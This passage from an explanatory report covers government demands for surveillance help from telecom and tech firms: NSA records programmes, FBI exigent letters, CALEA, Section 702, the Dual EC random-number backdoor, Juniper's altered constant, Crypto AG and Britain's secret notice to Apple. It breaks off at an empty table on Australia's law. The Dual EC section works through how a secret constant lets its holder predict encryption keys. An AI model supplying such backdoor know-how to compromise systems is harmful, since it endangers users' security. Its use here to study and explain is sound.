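The NSA's draft, which may complicate this account, describes a request to Company E for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, part of Qwest's territory. If E was Qwest, its chief executive agreed in February 2002 and its general counsel later turned the agency down. The draft doesn't name the company, and the two accounts could concern separate requests, but in both a company refused.

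### Court orders and immunity

After the newspaper story, one of the companies told the NSA it would rather have a court order than keep handing over call records at the President's request. The FISA court issued one in May 2006. The order gave the agency essentially the same bulk records, but limited who could use them and required more reporting to the Justice Department. By early 2007, court orders covered the rest of the programme and the last presidential authorisation had expired.

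The government had argued that the court was too slow for this work, and some evidence supports that. Under the January 2007 order, the number of foreign telephone numbers and email addresses that the NSA was monitoring fell from 11,000 to 3,000, largely because of the paperwork. It is harder to tell whether the lost coverage mattered. Hayden thought the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the September 11 hijackers. The inspectors general reported that the programme generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work and that most of its leads had no connection to terrorism. The CIA had no procedure for assessing whether the information was useful.

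Customers had meanwhile sued the companies. EFF's case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, relied on the *Declaration of Mark Klein in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required judges to dismiss such cases if the Attorney General certified one of several facts. One was that the company had received a written request stating that the President had authorised the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". Another was that the company had not helped. When the certification was secret, the judge could not reveal which ground applied, so the public file did not show whether the company had cooperated or refused. A federal judge dismissed *Hepting* in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the law in 2011.

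There is a reasonable argument for immunity. In the months after a terrorist attack, the government told the companies in official letters that the programme was legal, and they had no way to check. Holding them liable for the government's mistake seems unfair, and a company that fears liability will hesitate in the next emergency. But that hesitation was useful here, because it kept Company F out of the programme and led Company C to demand a written opinion. After 2008, a general counsel could reasonably expect Congress to rescue a company that went along, and so had less reason to ask difficult questions.

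### Telephone company staff in FBI offices

The FBI had its own arrangement with three telephone companies. Under contracts from 2003 and 2004, the companies placed employees with access to company databases in the offices of an FBI communications unit, according to a later inspector general's report quoted in emptywheel's *Company B (Verizon?*. Agents could ask these employees for call records in person.

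FBI agents were supposed to bring a subpoena or a national security letter. Many instead brought an "exigent letter", which cited an emergency and promised that the legal papers would follow. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) examined how the practice became routine. The FBI issued more than 700 of these letters between 2003 and 2006, covering about 3,000 telephone numbers according to the inspector general's first report on them, in 2007. Often there was no emergency, and nobody had asked for a subpoena.

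Glenn Fine, the inspector general, told Congress in 2010 that agents had also made even less formal requests, by email, by telephone, in person and on post-it notes. They also used what both sides called "sneak peeks", in which a company employee checked the records and told the agent what was there, so that the agent could decide whether a formal request was worth making. Fine found that the exigent letters had circumvented the law governing national security letters.

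One letter sought call records in an investigation of leaks to reporters. It said the FBI had already submitted subpoena requests to prosecutors, but the inspector general found that this was untrue. Officials later tried to correct the paperwork by issuing eleven "blanket" national security letters for records the bureau already had. Because agents had not documented which investigation a request belonged to, the FBI concluded that it had to purge the records of hundreds of telephone numbers that had not been tied to an open national security investigation.

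Senior officials may not have known about the practice. Willie Hulon, who ran the FBI's counterterrorism division for part of the period, told investigators that he assumed his staff were using the proper legal process. The practice could develop without anyone planning a secret programme, because the companies' staff sat a few desks away with the records on their screens, and following the proper process took longer.

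The bureau then found a new legal argument. In January 2010 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that the law let companies hand over some call records voluntarily, without legal process or an emergency. The department refused to publish the opinion, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled against EFF's Freedom of Information Act request for it.

### CALEA, a public duty to build interception in

Congress had already shown that a government can ask for an interception capability in the open. By the early 1990s the FBI feared that digital switches and mobile phones would make wiretaps impossible. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 answered by requiring telecommunications carriers to design their networks so that, when officials have a court order or other lawful authorisation, the carrier can:

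- isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them;
- isolate the information that identifies a call, such as the numbers at each end, if it is reasonably available;
- deliver both to the government at a location away from the carrier's premises;
- do this without the customer noticing, while protecting other people's communications.

Individual wiretaps are still secret under CALEA, but the wiretapping capability and its limits are public. The government may not dictate a particular design or forbid a new service. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. An employee of the carrier must switch on any interception inside the carrier's switching premises, so a room left entirely to the NSA could not have been used for CALEA wiretaps.

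The act also exempts "information services", a category that includes email and websites. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and a court upheld the extension in 2006. An AI chatbot would probably count as an information service. If so, CALEA does not let officials require an AI developer to build in interception, although it doesn't prevent them from asking.

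### Intruders who used the interception systems

Opponents of built-in interception have long argued that people it was not meant for will eventually use it. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the engineers Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs a case in which this happened in Greece. Vodafone Greece's Ericsson switches contained software for lawful interception, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system that operators use to set up taps and keep a record of them. In 2004, intruders planted a program in the switches that turned on the dormant interception function and sent copies of calls to prepaid mobile phones. For months they listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

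Because the proper management system was missing, no log recorded the taps. The program also hid itself from the lists that engineers normally check. It was discovered in early 2005 only because an update by the intruders interfered with text messages and customers complained. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence.

The second case was much larger. In 2024 American investigators found that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the country's biggest telephone companies. That November, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said in a statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. From the copied information, a foreign intelligence service could learn which of its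 agents the FBI was watching. In the statement, the agencies did not accuse the hackers of using the wiretap systems to start new taps, as the intruders in Greece had done.

By August 2025 the FBI said the hackers had hit at least 200 American organisations, with victims in 80 countries. American and allied agencies traced the wider campaign back to at least 2021 and linked it to three Chinese technology companies. CALEA made the networks more valuable to break into, but the hackers mostly entered through known flaws in network equipment, so it would be wrong to blame the law for the break-in. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November, arguing that the ruling had misread the law.

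### Who counts as a provider since 2024

The 2008 law that protected the companies also created Section 702 of FISA, which replaced informal letters with compulsory orders. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the FISA court approves the general terms of collection once a year, and agencies can then require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. No judge approves the individual targets. The orders can demand facilities and assistance as well as data, so they can affect how a network operates.

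Until 2024, directives under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) applied to communications providers with access to communications. One company objected that it wasn't that kind of provider, and the FISA court and its appeals court agreed. The company's line of business is redacted in the published rulings, but The New York Times reported that it was a data centre. Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities are exempt.

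Those words clearly cover data centres, including ones that run AI models, if the equipment handles people's messages. On a plain reading, they also cover many businesses that only maintain other people's computers or rent out space for them. The Justice Department promised to use the change only for the type of company in the court case. That promise is not in the statute, and the public can't check whether the department is keeping it because the type of company is officially secret. Later in 2024, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee tried and failed to write the narrower meaning into law.

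Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. In *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, McKinney (2026) celebrated the expiry on behalf of EFF, which objects mainly that the programme also collects Americans' messages. But the court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and the law lets collection continue until that runs out, so providers are still legally obliged to hand over data. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Civil liberties groups want any renewal to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for information about Americans. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill.

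## Dual EC: an encryption standard suspected of holding a secret key

A telephone company can copy a message for an intelligence agency, but the copy is of little use if the sender encrypted it well. As encryption spread to ordinary web pages, the NSA looked for ways to keep reading communications. One way was probably through a technical standard called Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers. The NSA supplied the method, the US standards agency approved it in 2006, and companies built it into their products. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output.

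The government had first sought access openly, by proposing the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip would have encrypted telephone calls, but two federal agencies would each have held half of each chip's key, and the halves would have been combined when officials had legal authority to listen. Because the proposal was public, people could challenge it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the part of the chip that gave the government access. The security company RSA helped lead the opposition, and the critics ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the televangelist Pat Robertson, according to Ball, Borger and colleagues, in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*. By 1996 the White House had backed down.

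### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Designers of modern encryption publish their methods so that other experts can look for flaws. Only the key is secret, and in a strong system an eavesdropper has no faster way to find it than trying every possible key. That protection disappears if the eavesdropper can predict which key a computer will choose.

Computers can collect true randomness from physical processes, but too slowly for the number of keys they need. They therefore feed a short random seed into a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches it into a long stream of numbers that look random. The program updates an internal state as it runs, and anyone who learns that state can calculate every later number.

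Some of these numbers are public. When a browser connects to a website, each side sends the other an unencrypted random number to make the connection unique. Either side may then use the next numbers from the same generator to make a secret key. The generator is safe only if an eavesdropper who sees the public numbers can learn nothing from them about the secret ones.

### Two points and a hidden state

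Dual EC gets its numbers from an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third. Adding together s copies of a point P gives another point, written sP. A computer can find sP from s and P quickly, even when s is enormous, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find s from P and sP on a well-chosen curve.

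The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. The hidden state is a number s. In each round, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe, the generator does two things:

1. It calculates sQ, takes the x-coordinate, throws away the first 16 of its 256 bits and releases the other 240 as output.
2. It calculates sP and takes the x-coordinate as the next state.

An observer who sees the output knows most of the x-coordinate of sQ. Recovering s from that would require solving the hard problem, so the design looks sound as long as P and Q have no known connection.

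### The attack that Shumow and Ferguson published

In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. They pointed out that P = dQ for some number d, because the number of points on this kind of curve is prime. Outsiders can't calculate d. But the standard did not explain where Q came from, and a designer could have picked a secret number, multiplied P by it to get Q, and then easily worked out d.

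Suppose an attacker knows d and sees an output that came from the point R = sQ. The attacker multiplies that point by d:

dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, from which the attacker can calculate everything that follows without finding s.

A small invented example makes this easier to check. It uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with remainders after division by 17, and sets Q = (5, 1), P = (0, 6) and d = 7. The hidden state is 3, and the example outputs the whole x-coordinate.

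| Step | Inside the generator | Attacker who knows d |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 3Q = (10, 6), so it releases 10 | Sees 10 and finds the point (10, 6) |
| Next state | 3P = (6, 3), so the state becomes 6 | 7 × (10, 6) = (6, 3), so the state is 6 |
| Second output | 6Q = (16, 13), so it releases 16 | Calculates 6Q and predicts 16 |

The curve has a second point with x-coordinate 10, (10, 11). Seven times that point is (6, 14), which gives the same state, so either point works. On a curve this small, anyone could find d by trying all the multiples of Q. The real curve has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, a 78-digit number, which is too many to try.

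The attacker now only has to work out the 16 discarded bits, which have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. About half of these don't correspond to any point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 candidates for the next state. The attacker runs each candidate forward and keeps the one that matches the output that follows. Shumow and Ferguson tried this with a Q they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state every time. They suggested discarding about half the bits instead, which would have left 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

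Their last slides said that they were not accusing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published the standard, of deliberately planting a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer had d.

The attack also works on real web connections. In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven other researchers put their own points into several widely used encryption libraries and attacked them with a 16-processor cluster. They broke one of RSA's libraries in under three seconds. Another took up to 64 minutes because its connections revealed only 28 consecutive bytes of output, so the attackers had to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16. A month after the team posted its results, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told a conference that nobody had managed such an attack with their own parameters.

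### How the NSA got it into three standards

NIST develops encryption standards for the civilian side of the US government, and companies around the world follow them. Academic cryptographers usually examine its proposals closely, but the NSA first took Dual EC to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), where membership is expensive, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which admits only national bodies. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, call this a clever way of avoiding early scrutiny. In 2003, the American delegation to ISO objected to an entire draft that most countries had approved. It supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later published.

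In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST employee, emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that Q could also be generated in a way that left nobody with a private key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. That private key is what an attacker needs to work out d. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this was significant.

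In January 2005, two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described the weakness in Dual EC, ways to close it, and ways to use it to give police access to encrypted traffic. Ferguson also reported the problem to ANSI's group that year. The US patent office sent the patent application to the Defense Department, which did not ask for secrecy. The application became public in July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed it for seven years.

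By Kelsey's later account, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it needed certification for devices already using them, and that other users could reasonably choose their own. That last option was almost useless under NIST's published text, because an appendix explained how to generate new points but advised against it, and a product that used them could not get the government certification that many buyers required. According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST had looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but it should have asked whether such corruption was possible.

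In June 2006 NIST approved Dual EC as one of four generators, even though it ran thousands of times slower than the alternatives and two papers that spring had shown that its output was slightly biased. The obvious fix for the bias, releasing fewer bits per round, would also have closed the back door.

A revision in March 2007 made the attack easier. The 2006 version let users mix extra input into the state between requests, which often broke the link between one output and the next state. The revision restored the link by adding another state update. The official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the state. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* (2014), a page by researchers studying the affair, suggests instead that the NSA realised NIST had accidentally disabled the back door and persuaded it to make the change. The researchers call this a theory, and no published document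 confirms it.

After the Microsoft talk, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor", and advised people not to use Dual EC at all. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

### The reported contract with RSA

Most cryptographers thought Dual EC was dead by the end of 2007. Yet RSA had made it the default in BSAFE, a set of encryption tools that other companies built into their own products. In December 2013, Reuters reported a possible reason in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013). Two people familiar with the contract said the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set Dual EC as the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous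 year.

Two days after the story appeared, RSA (2013) "categorically" denied having a secret contract to equip BSAFE with a generator that the company knew was flawed. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. It added that customers could always choose another generator, and that when doubts arose in 2007, it had relied on NIST to settle them.

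RSA denied knowing about the flaw or intending to weaken its products, but it did not deny taking the money. Its account of its motives may still be true. Several of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed said that officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as a secure advance, though most thought RSA had been wrong to agree. RSA's inaction in the six years after 2007 is harder to excuse, because it could have changed a default setting without waiting for NIST.

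At least nine security experts withdrew as speakers from RSA's 2014 conference, according to ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). RSA's executive chairman, Arthur Coviello, argued in his opening speech there that coverage of the NSA allegations had left out details that cleared the company.

### What the 2013 disclosures prove about intent

In September 2013, The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica published a joint investigation based on files from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. A budget document described a project costing more than $250 million a year to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of commercial products. One of its aims was to influence encryption standards. The reporters also learned that an American manufacturer had agreed to a government request to put a back door into computer hardware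 that a foreign intelligence target had ordered.

The journalists wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found. According to one memo, the agency eventually became the standard's "sole editor", and it privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". The first articles did not name Dual EC, but their description fitted no other standard.

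The intelligence agencies did not deny it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that terrorists and criminals also use codes, and that its agencies would not be doing their job if they didn't try to counter them. It added that the stories gave adversaries a road map. That is a serious reason to keep quiet about which codes an agency can break, but a much weaker defence of recommending a breakable one to American companies, whose communications the NSA is also supposed to protect.

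The mathematics proves that d exists and that whoever generated the points could have kept it. NIST's records and Kelsey's account establish that the NSA supplied the points, chose them in secret and stopped Johnson from discussing a safer method. The budget document and the memos strongly suggest that the agency kept d in order to read other people's traffic, but this remains an inference, because nobody outside the agency has seen d and no published file shows the NSA using it. Later writers often present the inference as fact. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025), for example, treats the Snowden files as confirmation that the NSA installed the back door on purpose.

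George gave an innocent explanation in 2014, saying that the NSA wanted Dual EC for its own devices and expected nobody else to use something so ugly and slow. If so, it is odd that the agency reportedly paid RSA to make it the default. An NSA employee also co-wrote a 2008 proposal to make web connections reveal longer random numbers, which would have cut the computation needed for the attack by a factor of about 65,000. The proposal's stated reason was "cryptographic parity", a nonstandard term that it does not define.

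Five days after the first articles, NIST reopened the standard for public comment, and that month it advised against using Dual EC. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) quotes NIST's acknowledgment that the standard had never described where the points came from. In April 2014, NIST dropped the algorithm from its draft revision, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It published the final version, without Dual EC, in 2015.

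### The changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

NSA officials use the term NOBUS for a weakness that "nobody but us" can exploit. Dual EC looks like an unusually good example, because even an expert who understands the back door can't use it without the secret key, d. That protection can still fail, as it did in one American company's firewalls.

In October 2008, Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which guard a company's network and encrypt its internet traffic. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's and passed the output through a second, older generator, which should have hidden the raw numbers an attacker needs. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, for which researchers took apart dozens of versions of the software, explains that the second generator's loop never ran. The loop was written to stop when a counter reached 32, but the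 Dual EC step used the same counter and left it at 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of raw output, and the same release lengthened the random numbers that the device sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32.

Anyone who knew the secret value d for Juniper's Q could now read customers' traffic. Juniper has never explained how it generated Q, so it is unknown whether anyone knew d.

In 2012 someone broke in and replaced Juniper's Q with another. The intruder had to alter only that constant and a matching test value. For the next three years Juniper itself distributed the altered software to customers, and in 2013 it assured them that its own Q and the second generator kept them safe. By then the devices contained the intruder's Q, and the second generator had never run. No test of the output could have revealed the switch, since numbers made with one Q look just as random as numbers made with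 another. (Hidden behaviour in AI models raises a similar problem.)

Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Its first repair restored the old Q, and it removed Dual EC only after the press reported the researchers' findings. To check their account, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted the connections they recorded.

Juniper told congressional investigators that it had used Dual EC at a customer's request, but would not name the customer, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear* (2021) identified the customer as the Department of Defense. Three Juniper employees and a former senior intelligence official said that the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected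 back door, and some objected. If this is right, the request reached Juniper as an ordinary contract term, and NIST's approval of Dual EC gave the company a reason to accept it.

Bloomberg also reported, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, that Juniper's investigators had blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry objected to attributing attacks to China without conclusive evidence. When Bloomberg published its account, the US government had not publicly blamed anyone. The NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about Dual EC, but later said it couldn't find the report.

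Juniper's general counsel told Wyden that its use of Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. Matthew Green, one of the researchers, agreed that the hackers hadn't broken in through the algorithm, but said they had apparently used their access to turn it into a tool for spying. Anyone able to edit a company's source code can plant a new back door. But building one from nothing would have taken far more extensive changes than altering what Juniper had already built, and a reviewer would have been more likely to spot them.

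The intruders changed the product so that a secret number of their own would work in place of the NSA's. They did not steal the NSA's number, and so far as anyone knows, nobody else has it. The claim that "nobody but us" can use a backdoor may therefore be true of the mathematics but false of a product that many people can modify. The same objection came up again over Britain's demand on Apple.

### Crypto AG

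The most complete way to control a company's products secretly is to own the company. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, based on an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell machines whose codes they could break. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993. Most of the staff did not know who owned the company, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months on suspicion of spying.

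## Britain's secret notice to Apple

Unlike the CIA, which could control Crypto AG's machines because it owned the company, Britain's government can demand access to a company's data by issuing a technical capability notice, a secret order under a public statute. In early 2025 it reportedly gave Apple a notice covering the strongest encryption Apple offers for cloud storage. Apple was legally barred from telling anyone and could not refuse, whereas the telegraph executives of 1945 were free to refuse but had no legal protection if they agreed. A judge had to approve the notice before Apple received it, and Apple could challenge it before a tribunal.

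### How the government issues a notice

Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, give a notice to a postal or telecommunications operator. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The legal scholars Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that it obliges the company to develop and keep the ability to help once a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption that the company applied. The process has five steps:

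1. The Home Secretary consults the company and weighs the likely benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility, the cost and any other effects on the company.
2. The Home Secretary decides that the notice is necessary to ensure the company can help with warrants and data requests under the Act, and that its demands are proportionate to the aim.
3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, reviews both conclusions. The commissioner asks roughly what a court would ask in judicial review: whether the decision was lawful and rational, with due care for privacy. If the commissioner refuses, the Home Secretary can ask the chief commissioner to decide.
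4. The company receives the notice in writing, with a deadline, and must comply.
5. The company can refer the notice back for review, and need not carry out the disputed parts in the meantime. A technical board considers feasibility and cost, and a Judicial Commissioner considers proportionality. If the Home Secretary still wants the notice, the company's last resort is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about British surveillance.

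Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* bars the company and its staff from disclosing the existence or contents of a notice without the Home Secretary's permission. The government can enforce this ban, and the duty to comply, through the civil courts, including against a company abroad if the notice concerns intercepting messages or obtaining metadata ("communications data" in the Act).

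Parliament amended the Act in 2024, mostly in the government's favour. While a company waits for a review, it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help the government. The government can also order a company to give advance warning of such changes, which could include new encryption. The definition of an operator now covers companies that run a system entirely from abroad, if another company uses that system to serve people in Britain. One amendment helps companies by making a notice lapse after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements.

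### Why Apple could not comply without changing iCloud

By default, Apple encrypts the backups and photos in iCloud, its storage service, but keeps the keys in its own data centres, so it can decrypt the files and hand them over when police bring a valid warrant.

Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting that protects most of this data with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the user's own devices hold the keys. Apple stores the encrypted files but can't read them. Apple still holds the keys for iCloud mail, contacts and calendars, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an account by the anoni.net community.

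Investigators with a warrant for an ADP user's photos therefore get nothing they can read, even if Apple cooperates. To give them readable photos, Apple would have to change the product. It could release software that makes a user's phone send Apple a copy of the keys, or stop offering ADP.

On 21 February 2025 Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. People who already had it kept it, because Apple cannot turn the setting off remotely. The user has to turn it off, and the device then sends Apple the keys. Apple has told these users that they will eventually have to do this to keep their iCloud accounts, but 21 months after it stopped offering ADP to new users, it had not set a deadline.

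### From a press leak to the 2025 ruling

The public first heard of the notice on 7 February 2025, when The Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served it on Apple in January. According to the newspaper, the notice demanded a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material and applied to users in other countries too. If so, withdrawing Advanced Data Protection in Britain would not have been enough to comply. The Times then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the story, but in public the government would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed.

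Apple took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the Home Office asked the judges to keep the existence of the claim secret. On 5 March it asked them not to list the coming hearing publicly. The judges refused, explaining in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) that a hearing held entirely in secret would be "a truly extraordinary step". They listed the hearing without naming the parties. On 7 April they ruled that the public could know that Apple was suing the Home Secretary and that the case concerned technical capability notices. They did not say whether Apple had received one.

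By then the American government had objected. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had written to two members of Congress that forcing Apple to create a backdoor would clearly violate Americans' privacy. President Donald Trump told The Spectator magazine that he had told the British "you can't do this", and compared the demand to something you hear about in China. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

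Six weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The new order covered only British users, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, which summarizes the newspaper's later reporting. The tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim because of a "change of circumstances" that it did not describe. Keenan and Basri infer that the government either withdrew and reissued the notice or substantially changed it, under American pressure. If they are right, that pressure led Britain to narrow the demand before any British court had considered whether it was lawful.

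### The tribunal's confirmation in November 2026

Someone also requested information about the notice under Britain's freedom of information law. In February 2026, the law's regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office was entitled to refuse to confirm or deny that it held any, citing an exemption for information connected with security bodies.

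Apple brought a new claim in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, with two individuals, had already brought one, and the tribunal considered both claims at a hearing in September. On 19 November it confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to Keenan and Basri, no court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

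The policy of neither confirming nor denying has a sensible basis. If officials denied only the false reports, their silence about the others would reveal that those were true, so they must apply the policy consistently for it to work. The tribunal also had to give considerable weight to the Home Secretary's view of the danger. But there was little evidence for that view. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Office said it had investigated the newspaper stories and identified no government source, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 ruling had harmed national security.

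The judges inferred that the British government had authorised officials to brief the press. The government had also allowed Apple to brief people in the American administration. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) quotes a letter from two members of Congress, who wrote that Apple could discuss the matter with the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but could not discuss it in further detail with Congress. The secrecy rule had thus let the British government choose which American officials could hear about the demand. Given these disclosures, the tribunal held that adversaries would learn nothing significant from official confirmation.

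The ruling is narrow. The judges agreed with the government that publishing the notice's contents, along with all the evidence from both sides, would damage national security. They also issued two fuller judgments in secret and held part of the September hearing without Apple or the campaigners, though a lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued in support of their interests. Apple has more legal rights than a company facing an informal request, but it may never see all of the government's reasons.

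### What the tribunal still has to decide

The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. If the government gave Apple the current notice in September 2025, as the Financial Times reported, it will expire in September 2027 unless the government renews or extends it.

The contents of the notice are unconfirmed. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, written before the November ruling, points out that the public does not know what Apple has to do and cannot even be sure that the reported events are connected. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing ADP from British users. This is plausible for a notice limited to Britain, though some British users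 still have ADP. It would also explain why Apple is still suing, because a notice it can satisfy only by withholding ADP prevents it from bringing ADP back.

Apple argues that the Act does not let the government regulate the security or privacy services a company offers. The Act's wording gives the government a good answer, since it expressly allows regulations on removing "electronic protection" that an operator has applied and on the security of the operator's services. It is still arguable whether Apple or the user applies the encryption in ADP, because Apple writes the software but the user turns it on and holds the keys.

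Apple's other argument, which looks stronger, is that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires. In a 2024 case about the messaging service Telegram, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia could not make a company decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages if doing so would weaken encryption for everyone. British courts must take such rulings into account but need not follow them. A notice limited to cloud storage in one country, with a warrant needed for each person's data, also differs from the Russian order.

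### The government's case for access

After the November ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals must not be able to operate beyond the reach of the law. A judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, parcel or car, and the government sees no reason to treat online storage differently. The spokesperson said Apple had lawfully helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The government also says elected ministers and independent judges should make such decisions, rather than the boards of technology companies.

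Much of this is persuasive. Most iCloud users never turned ADP on, so Apple can already read much of what they store, and the notice would change little for them. An investigator with a warrant for a child abuser's photos has a much better claim to see them than a company has to prevent anyone from ever seeing them. The reported demand is also less reckless than a secret flaw like the one in Dual EC, because Apple would keep the keys and officials would have to ask for each person's data.

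The objection is that a hacker could steal a key Apple holds, or another government could demand it. Gabbard warned that hostile states could exploit a backdoor, and in 2024 the Salt Typhoon hackers broke into American telephone companies and copied information subject to court-ordered requests. People with particular reason to fear such an attack, such as journalists and dissidents, lose the most, and they are also among the most likely to turn on Advanced Data Protection (ADP). The comparison with a house search is weak here, since searching one house does not make everyone else's less secure.

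The case for keeping the notice's existence secret is much weaker. As Martin notes, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a 2018 essay that outsiders would probably find out how such a scheme worked, and that knowing about it would not be enough to drive criminals to other services. Users could also see that ADP was gone.

### The FBI's public attempt in 2016

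In February 2016 the FBI asked a court in California to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino County the previous December. The county owned the phone, which it had issued to the attacker for work, and consented to the search. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong passcodes and let the FBI try passcodes quickly by computer. The request to build this capability was public. Apple published its objections the same day the judge issued the order, and dozens of companies and experts sent the court their views.

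The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. In a separate case in New York, another judge ruled that the act did not authorize the kind of order the government wanted. The FBI dropped the California case in March, before it was decided, after paying an outside group to get into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the bureau had not fully explored its own options before going to court. Apple's customers knew throughout the dispute what the government wanted, while British users had to rely on leaks to learn what theirs had asked for.

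### Australia's three levels

Australia passed a law in December 2018 that sorts requests by how much they demand:

| Instrument | Who issues it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
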